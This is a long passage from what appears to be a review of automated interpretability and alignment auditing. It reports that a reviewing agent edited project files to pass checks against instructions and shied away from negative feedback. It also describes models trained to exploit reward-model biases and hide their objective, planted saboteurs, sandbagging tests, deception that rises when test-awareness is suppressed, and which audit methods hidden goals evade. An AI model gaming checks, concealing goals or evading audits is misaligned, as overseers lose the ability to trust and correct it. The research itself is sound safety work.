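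MechEvalAgent agreed with the human raters on over 80% of the checks, but most checks were passes, so a program that passed everything would also have agreed with the raters most of the time. The number of problems it found is more informative. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the raters found, as well as 51 that they didn't. It usually took less than half an hour to evaluate a project by an agent and around an hour to evaluate one by human researchers, while the raters took 2.2 hours per project on average.

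Some of the 51 extra problems are minor or debatable. Agreement between the raters and MechEvalAgent was lowest, at 30–40%, on whether repeated code was redundant. The raters gave MechEvalAgent's assessments more than 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they had helped to create the system. An independent group would need to confirm the extra problems before anyone could say how many matter.

The raters also made mistakes that running the code could correct. One criticized an agent for switching to a different model without a reason, but the code would switch only if the first model failed to load. But a rater also noticed that an agent had presented an effect of +0.13 as a result for a whole task when it came from translation alone. MechEvalAgent missed this problem and 19 others.

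To measure the value of running the code, Bai and colleagues tested one version of the system that could read only the final report and another that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the raters fell to about 45% on average, slightly worse than tossing a coin for each check, because these versions gave failing marks to far too many projects. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since a system that can't run code can't confirm that it works. Even so, the result is a strong argument against trusting a model judge that only reads research papers.

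The reviewing agent had some of the faults it was supposed to detect. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to change them. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes. The agent also tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used unclear wording in the checklist as a reason to pass a project, so the researchers ran every assessment three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed each time.

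Chenhao Tan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an agent like MechEvalAgent. He thinks the bottleneck has moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing the results and deciding whether to trust them. Goodfire also finds that human checking limits how many experiments its agents can usefully run. It considers the backlog less serious than in software, where agents may write a program that nobody understands. In its view, researchers can set an unreviewed experiment aside and continue their own work. However, they can no longer do so once someone relies on the experiment's result.

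## Judging whether an explanation captures a model's goals

AI companies already use interpretability results when deciding whether to release a model, and they often most want to know what the model is trying to achieve. A claim about a goal goes further than a claim about a mechanism. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active whenever a model adds a film recommendation to an answer. They can then predict that the model will recommend films on similar prompts. If they conclude that the model does it *in order to* get a high score from whatever grades it, they are also predicting what it would do if it could edit the grading program, even though nobody has ever put it in that position. Claims about goals are useful because they let researchers predict behavior in untested situations, which also makes the claims hard to check.

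### One feature and several possible goals

The film recommendations come from a real case. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models that grade answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained Llama on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, and finally to resist attempts to make it reveal its objective.

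One feature from a sparse dictionary was active when the model recommended a film, wrote a needless decimal, gave a country's population in brackets or urged people to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. In the original Llama, it had been active mainly on technical text, including some about machine learning.

This is what we would expect if the model wanted high scores from its graders. But the model might instead want to please its users and believe that they like these things. Or it might have dozens of separate habits and no overall goal, with a feature that is active on anything resembling the invented documents. To tell these apart, researchers need situations in which they lead to different behavior:

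| New situation | Wants high scores | Wants to please users | Has separate habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bias the model has read about, but that training never rewarded it for exploiting | Exploits it | Exploits it only if users would seem to approve | Ignores it |
| A prompt describing a new bias of the grader that users dislike | Exploits it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Convincing evidence that nobody will grade the answer | Stops exploiting biases | Continues if users seem to approve | Continues |

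Sheshadri and colleagues ran the first test by leaving five biases out of the preference training. The model exploited those five as well, which is evidence against the idea that it learned each bias as a separate habit. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers didn't generalize in this way, so what the model learned depended on the training method as well as the list of biases.

More tests would rule out more possibilities, but not all of them. A model that always aims for high scores would pass the same tests as one that aims for them only until it has a chance to do something else. As with circuits, many explanations can fit the same results, but with goals, the untested situations are the ones people care about most.

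### The auditing game

To measure how well auditors can discover a model's goal, researchers need to know the goal already. They therefore give a model a chosen goal and call it a *model organism*. This is the only setting where they can check a claim about a model's goal against a known answer.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an *auditing game* in which four teams of people investigated Anthropic's original model without knowing its objective. Three of the teams found it. Their techniques included a sparse autoencoder, and inspecting its active features helped reveal the objective. But the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents, and an auditor of an ordinary model couldn't count on that.

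Auditors also used unusual prompts to get information about reward-model biases. This information appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the *user's* next message, and in 11.4% when it completed a third-person statement about "the assistant". Both techniques almost completely failed on the replication after its final stage of training, even though the two models had much the same objective. Whether an audit technique works therefore depends on how the model learned to hide its goal, as well as on the goal itself.

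A person can play the game only once per model, because someone who knows the answer can't help test another tool on that model. Anthropic built auditing agents partly because it can start any number of copies that don't know the answer.

### The auditing agents of 2025

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents. The first, an investigator, played the same game as the human teams and could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one investigation, it used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

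A single investigator solved the game 13% of the time. It tended to settle on an early hypothesis and stop looking for others. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the success rate might be lower on an unfamiliar model.

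The second agent received a description of a behavior and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

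These agents had different tasks, so their success rates aren't comparable. Testing for sycophancy is much easier than discovering that sycophancy is the problem, because an agent that tests for it is given the hypothesis it would otherwise have to find.

### AuditBench

One planted goal is too few to show which tools are generally useful. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviors across 56 models, including a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behavior in some models with example conversations and in others with documents that described it. They then taught the models not to confess by training them to imitate evasive answers, and for some models the training also penalized confessions.

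Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per investigation, which succeeded if a model judge rated any of them a match for the hidden behavior. This standard is generous because an auditor of a real model would have to decide which guess to believe.

With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were *black-box*, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. In the most successful, a second model wrote many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. *White-box* tools, which read or change the model's activations, helped with only one of the four kinds of model:

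| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned to hide it | Average change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Training that also penalized confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Training that also penalized confessions | −3.8 points |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some white-box results were less impressive when compared with black-box alternatives. In one test, an agent investigated a model that argued against regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to particular laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because features related to AI governance suggested what to ask about. With either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

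Tools that produced good evidence didn't always help the agent, either. One planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found a strong clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool steered models toward honesty, but the steered models often produced false confessions. The agent wasted time investigating these, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

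Another problem with such comparisons is that a white-box tool may appear to reveal something internal when it has only led the auditor to ask better questions. *Pando* (2026), another benchmark, therefore compares each white-box method with a black-box one that has the same budget and the same set of questions and answers. It also varies whether the model explains itself truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting the model did at least as well as every white-box method. Interpretability therefore matters most for models that hide their reasons, and AuditBench's white-box tools had mixed results on such models.

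Barez and colleagues expect that a model would have difficulty hiding deception from a sufficiently capable agent with a range of tools. They may be right, especially since Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available. But they acknowledge that current mechanistic tools have not given agents a clear advantage.

### Are planted goals easier to find?

The most serious objection to all these results is that planting a goal leaves traces that ordinary training may not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models altered by other kinds of training on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its version from before that training on unrelated web text, then subtracted one set of activations from the other at each of the first five tokens.

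The average difference alone often revealed the subject of the training. Training on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". Compared with agents that could only prompt the models, an agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

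Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to training examples that all shared one subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes made the models learn the intended behavior less well.

Later work found that the easy remedy this suggested, mixing in unrelated training data, is unreliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so a stronger quirk couldn't explain why one model was easier to read. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to detect in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four.

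Two other changes had more effect. One was building the quirk into the data for a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards. The other was *distillation*, in which a second model learns the quirk from the first model's answers. Using activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, an investigator found the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. A tool's score on a single planted goal therefore depends heavily on how the goal was planted.

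Audits may also look better than they are when the audited models often state their biases in their outputs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models and found a strong correlation (0.79) between how often a model stated its bias and whether a black-box audit found it.

One answer to the objection is to plant goals in more realistic ways. AuditBench and Szablewski and colleagues both recommend testing tools on models that learned their behavior by several methods, and distillation provides hard cases with little effort. Researchers also know how many goals they planted, so they can measure how many an auditor missed. They can't do this with an ordinary model, where an auditor who finds seven problems doesn't know whether there were seven or seventy. But planted goals are limited to those somebody thought of planting, and it is uncertain how closely any planting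 method resembles the way goals arise in ordinary training.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead studied strange behavior that no one had intended. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min). It said randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

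Their program found thousands of such cases and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. It then turned the results into a prediction task, in which Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if it moved the rate at which the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15 points.

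Opus made no better predictions with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in words, than it did from the conversation alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and after another model tried overnight to improve the prompts and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues give a plausible reason why these tools do better on planted goals. A planted goal can show up as an odd concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word the model has learned to protect, whereas the cause of Gemma's mistake was in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behavior but seldom the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal connection for only 0.6% of the proposed edits that actually changed the behavior.

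Defenders of these tools can reply that the tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior, and found that Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behavior alone. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Four cases are few, but they include some of the best public evidence for using these tools to suggest hypotheses.

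The study was limited to tools that read activations. It excluded steering and activation patching because changing activations would have come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. Most of the behaviors were closer to odd mistakes than to goals, and all had causes that someone could test by editing a prompt. The tools might do better on causes that no prompt edit can isolate, but Karvonen and colleagues see the failure as a bad sign for those harder cases. That seems the more reasonable reading until someone shows that the tools work on them.

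### Internal evidence in a system card

A *system card* is a report that a company publishes on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, is a good example of such judgments in practice, because its alignment assessment draws on the model's internals as well as its behavior.

Anthropic measured the activity of sparse dictionary features in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online summary of the card, the features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to find which features most influenced what the model did. *Section 4b* of the summary describes a program that sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and looked for features related to deception, cheating on tasks and awareness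 of being tested.

Anthropic used these measurements to infer what the model was representing while it acted. *Section 4a* reports that features related to concealment and rule-breaking were regularly active when the model did something it shouldn't, even if its written reasoning showed no sign of either. Anthropic also concluded that the model sometimes considered, without writing it down, how a grader would score its work. Overall, Anthropic concluded that it had found no coherent misaligned goals, but that the remaining risks weren't negligible.

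These inferences differ in strength. Auditors can measure directly whether a feature was active. They can be less certain that "avoiding suspicion" is the right label, as with any feature label. Even if the label is right, the feature might be active because the model was hiding something, or because it recognized that its action would *look* suspicious. To conclude from many such episodes that the model has no misaligned goal, auditors also have to make a judgment about everything they didn't see.

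Anthropic also ran a causal test on Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, it behaved deceptively more often. This is better evidence than an active feature, because it shows that the model's behavior in the tests depended partly on a representation it might not have in ordinary use.

Most of the people who checked these conclusions worked for Anthropic, the company that had drawn them. Its alignment and interpretability staff took part in a 24-hour test period before the company made Mythos Preview available in its internal agentic tools. Mythos Preview later reviewed the alignment report for Opus 4.7. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement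 may reflect shared assumptions. It argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Anthropic has also tested part of its own process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to judge them. He identified all five correctly.

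The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the relevant transcripts for the other two, including one with explicit reasoning about a hidden goal of sabotage, but left this evidence out when it summarized thousands of transcripts. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues stress that the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so the result doesn't show that an audit would catch a model trained to do so.

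### What can be checked separately

A program can settle several of the questions involved in judging a model's goals. If an explanation predicts that the model will exploit a bias it hasn't exploited before, the program can write new prompts and count how often the model does so. If an explanation names a cause, the program can edit the prompt and measure the change. Karvonen and colleagues did this for about one or two dollars per investigation. The program can also suppress a feature and check whether the behavior stops. Each of these tests can refute a proposed goal, and an agent can run them without anyone having to trust its opinion.

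Asking the model takes even less effort, but the evidence is mixed on whether a model can report anything about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior, and the models' predictions improved a great deal. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted the changes equally well, so the models showed no sign of special access to their own workings. Two earlier studies that tested models on prompts with planted hints reached opposite conclusions about such access.

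Somebody still has to think of the rival goals and of situations that would separate them. Some situations can't be tried safely, and others can't be staged convincingly if the model recognizes a test. Somebody also has to decide how much it means when an audit finds nothing. On AuditBench's hardest models, the agent found the hidden behavior 22.2% of the time, averaged over all the tools. Suppose that people initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If an audit with that success rate finds nothing, the chance is now:

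0.10 × 0.778 / (0.10 × 0.778 + 0.90) = 0.08

The audit has lowered the probability that the model has a hidden goal only from 10% to 8%. An audit that finds 90% of hidden goals would have lowered it to about 1%. This calculation requires the audit's success rate, which nobody knows for goals that arose in ordinary training.

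## Does automating interpretability require general models?

Most feature-labeling tools and interpretability agents run on general models, which companies train on broad data and people use for many different tasks. The claim that automating interpretability requires such a model could mean that the work requires broad knowledge of the world, the abilities of the best current models, or the ability to work alone for hours or days. Any of these could be true without the others, since a small, old model may be able to recognize a tax form, and a program with no knowledge of the world can run for a week.

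### Broad knowledge

The argument that automation requires broad knowledge has three premises:

1. Labeling features and proposing hypotheses require knowledge of many subjects.
2. Anyone who automates interpretability has to automate these subtasks.
3. Only general models can supply the knowledge.

The first premise is well supported. Cammarata's "pr" neuron made sense only to someone who could read Base64 and Bengali, and a program can't search for a variable that nobody has thought of.

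Whether researchers need to automate these subtasks depends on their goal. Searching for circuits, training sparse dictionaries and checking formal proofs don't require a language model. These methods are enough for a researcher who wants a small, faithful circuit or a proven bound, although a person still has to choose the behavior or state the property. Finding out whether a feature responds only to tax forms or to forms of any kind takes more than these methods.

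It is harder to tell whether only a general model can supply the knowledge. A simple program can list the tokens whose logits a feature raises, but somebody still has to notice what "iceberg", "lifeboat" and "captain" have in common. The best evidence that this doesn't require a general model would be a specialized explainer that wasn't built from one. Researchers have trained several specialized explainers, but the best-known ones all started as general models.

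### Training a model to read activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced one such method, LatentQA, in 2024. They trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Barez and colleagues explain that each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. A program gives the model under study an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and saves the resulting activations. The question might be about the model's tone. A commercial language model writes the instructions, questions and answers.

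The right answer is therefore known in advance, but it describes the instruction, and the saved activation may not contain that information. If the activation doesn't, training rewards the explainer for a plausible guess.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on a wider range of questions. Each of their oracles was a copy of the subject model, fine-tuned by LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights. A typical prompt reads "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the activations to the residual stream at those positions:

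new vector = old vector + length of old vector × (activation / length of activation)

If the old vector has length 20 and the activation has length 300, the formula shrinks the activation to length 20 before adding it. The oracle can then read activations from any layer without further adjustment, but it receives only an activation's direction, not its size.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. Some came from LatentQA. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the text that produced the activations, a task that needs no labels and works on any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

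Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other training had altered, although the oracles had never seen activations from an altered model:

| Test | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name a secret word that the model only hints at | 21% | 4% (best earlier white-box method) |
| Find a hidden instruction that the model is following | 59% | 52% (best earlier white-box method) |
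| Identify the subject of harmful training | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 (earlier white-box method) |
| Give an invented person's favorite food, sport and so on | About 14% | About 5% (same models without oracle training) |

An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35% on the invented people, but the amount of oracle training made no clear difference there. The four main tests included guessing a user's gender, and the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of them.

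These results are useful, and the training took little compute, but an oracle's answer to a single question is often wrong. The oracles also tend to answer even when they have little evidence, because nobody trained them to express doubt. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle doesn't reveal the mechanism behind its answer. Researchers can't break the answer into parts and test them, as they can with a circuit.

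*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a further problem, *text inversion*, in which an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from that text. A correct answer would then reveal nothing about how the subject model works. The questions about invented people avoid this problem because the prompt contains only a name and the facts are in the subject model's weights. The open models' low accuracy on those questions is therefore more informative than a high score on film reviews would be. The paper also reports that oracles give vague and made-up answers, and describes attempts to reduce them by using better conversations in the training data and activations from several layers at once.

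Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. The oracles didn't help predict the effects of editing prompts, and they revealed planted quirks much less often in distilled models. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) couldn't reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained weights. It reports no score for LatentQA, because a broken version would have made the paper's own method look better. Karvonen and colleagues got good results from LatentQA's data, but with a different setup. They added the activations one layer later than the original method, which raised accuracy on the hidden-instruction test by 11 points.

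*Doc2LoRA* also tested a general model without special training, by inserting activations from Qwen3-4B into a new prompt for the same model. When asked what the document was about, the model answered that the document was empty. When prompted to continue a scientific abstract instead, it produced some information about the topic, but 100 of its 500 answers collapsed into repetition.

An off-the-shelf general model is therefore a poor reader of activations, even its own. But an activation oracle is still a general model, fine-tuned for a few hours or days, and its English and its knowledge of pirates and board games come from its original training. Broad training seems to help in the fine-tuning too. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, the oracles did best when Karvonen and colleagues used all three kinds of training data. These explainers show that specialization is worthwhile, but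 not that a general model is unnecessary.

### Transluce's oversight models

Transluce's *Research* page describes a more ambitious version of this idea. The nonprofit is training "Oversight Foundation Models", which it wants to be "superhuman at quantifying, testing, and answering questions about other models' behavior". Its *Foundation Models for Oversight*, from July 2026, gives a detailed plan for building one but no results yet.

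The plan turns each question about a subject model into a short Python program. Suppose someone wants to know when the model *sandbags*, or deliberately does worse than it could. The program would work as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 20 tasks that fit a description, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. The subject model attempts each task twice, once with the words "SAFETY EVAL" at the top.
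3. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rates the technical skill of every answer from 0 to 10.
4. The program records whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the warning. It then records the description of the tasks.

The oversight model learns to predict each recorded item from the code and the items before it. Because the description comes last, a researcher with a program that measures an effect can use the trained model to search for its causes. For example, the researcher can tell the model that the rating fell by more than 1.5 points, and it will predict which kinds of task would have that effect.

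Transluce would collect about 100,000 such programs by having a language model turn experiments from published papers into code. Running each program on about 10,000 inputs would give about a billion training examples. The first trials would use only about 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and each stage would have to succeed before the next began.

Predicting typical results wouldn't be enough to find rare behavior, so Transluce also plans to train the model as an investigator. In the simplest case, the investigator proposes a prompt and a response that together show some behavior, and earns:

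reward = log P(prompt) + log P(response) − log P(proposal) + λ × judge's rating

The first term favors prompts that people might write. The second favors responses that the subject model is likely to give. Subtracting the log-probability of the investigator's own proposal rewards it for proposing varied examples instead of repeating one. The last term, weighted by λ, rewards it for eliciting the behavior. As a hypothetical example, the investigator is searching for prompts that make the subject switch languages without being asked. A question about the Portuguese word "saudade" might work, but a prompt that requests half an answer in Spanish doesn't count because it asks for the switch.

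Transluce argues that the training data can never be "wrong" because the recorded results come from actually running the programs, but this only guarantees that the record matches what the programs returned. In the sandbagging example, the results depend on Qwen3-32B's ratings, so an oversight model could learn that judge's mistakes along with the subject's behavior. The rating might also fall because the warning confuses the subject model rather than because it is holding back. A reader of Transluce's earlier post, *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, asked how the training would work for tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers.

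The plan has one major advantage over activation oracles. The finished assistant would return a program and inputs for it, so anyone could rerun the experiment and easily check whether the effect appeared, such as a fall in the rating. Deciding whether the program captures the original question would still take judgment, and Transluce plans to have people rate this.

Such a model would be specialized, but general models would write its programs and test inputs and often judge the results. Transluce leaves open whether to continue training an existing model or train a new one from scratch. Only a model trained from scratch could be evidence that an explainer needn't begin as a general model.

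### Frontier ability

A stronger claim is that only the best current models will do. It also has three premises:

1. More capable general models are better at interpretability.
2. Less capable ones are too unreliable to be useful.
3. A model can't explain another model that is more capable than itself.

SAEScientist-Bench, where agents search a sparse dictionary for the feature that best represents a concept, provides some evidence that general ability helps. Tan and colleagues compared the agents' overall scores with their models' rankings on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures general ability. The rank correlation was 0.800, where 1 means identical order. But the comparison covered at most ten models, and even with all ten, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.95. The agents also ran in two different software environments, which may have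 affected their scores.

Less capable models could still do much of the task. GPT-5.6 Luna came last overall, but the features it chose were fairly selective. Claude Opus 5 beat the older Opus 4.8 by 2.8 points overall, about half the standard deviation across Opus 4.8's runs.

The best models also misread their own results, as Opus 5 did with its Portuguese feature. A cheaper model with a script that catches such mistakes might be more useful than a frontier model without one.

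Every agent in the benchmark studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from 2024, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a weak model can explain a strong one. Neither do the studies in which GPT-4 labeled GPT-2 XL's neurons and Claude Opus 4.1 explained circuits in GPT-2 Small. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant known answers in a strong model and have explainers of increasing ability look for them.

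The closest results concern whether the explainer has to be the same model as the subject. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models explained their own computations better than a different model did, though the different model partly succeeded. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage when models learned to predict how edits would change their behavior. Neither result shows how much less capable than its subject an explainer could be. This matters because people might trust a small, well-studied model more than a copy of the model they are auditing.

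### Long autonomous action

Interpretability research requires many decisions in a row, because the result of one experiment often determines what to try next. The argument for autonomy starts from this fact. Its last premise is that a general model making those decisions on its own will reach better answers than a fixed procedure or a model that gets only one attempt.

A program can make a long series of decisions without being a general model, as ACDC and MechRL's agent do when they search for a circuit. But they choose from a fixed list of edges, so they cannot generate new experiments, such as testing a name-copying head on company names.

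The evidence that autonomy improves the answers is weak. Haklay and colleagues' agent did no better overall than a single pass, and longer searches didn't reliably help on SAEScientist-Bench. In Anthropic's auditing game, combining the findings of many investigators worked much better than relying on one. Several short investigations may therefore use computing power better than one long one. But none of these studies gave an agent a research question and several days to answer it.

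### Whether general models are enough

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did give agents that much time. They took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional credits for GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

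Both papers involved the insides of models, but neither was an interpretability study. One was about whether researchers could control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was about building a detector that would use a model's activations and gradients to warn when the model's accuracy on tables of data had dropped.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the agent software, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

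The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. They thought the initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents abandoned these ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had 110 hours left.

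It then wrote a paper arguing that signals inside the model had no advantage over ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The same mistake would be dangerous in an audit, where an agent that had tried six ways of finding a hidden goal without success might report that there wasn't one.

The agents' own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This suggests that current models may be better at criticizing research than at fixing it. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewing agent might reject everything. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers.

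Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. The lead researchers also say they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A second run on the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, had a similar outcome, so the problem probably wasn't specific to one model. Sol did use real-world data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

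The results are most relevant to subtasks without a reliable score, such as choosing a question or deciding whether the evidence supports a conclusion. They give little reason to doubt that a general model could run a circuit search, since the agents managed harder engineering than that. But Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, warn that speeding up only part of the work may not speed up the whole very much. This is known as Amdahl's law:

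new total time = share of work not sped up + (share sped up / speedup)

Suppose searching, training and running tests take half the time in an interpretability project, and agents make this work 100 times faster. The project would still take 0.5 + 0.5 / 100 = 0.505 of the original time, so it would finish only about twice as fast.
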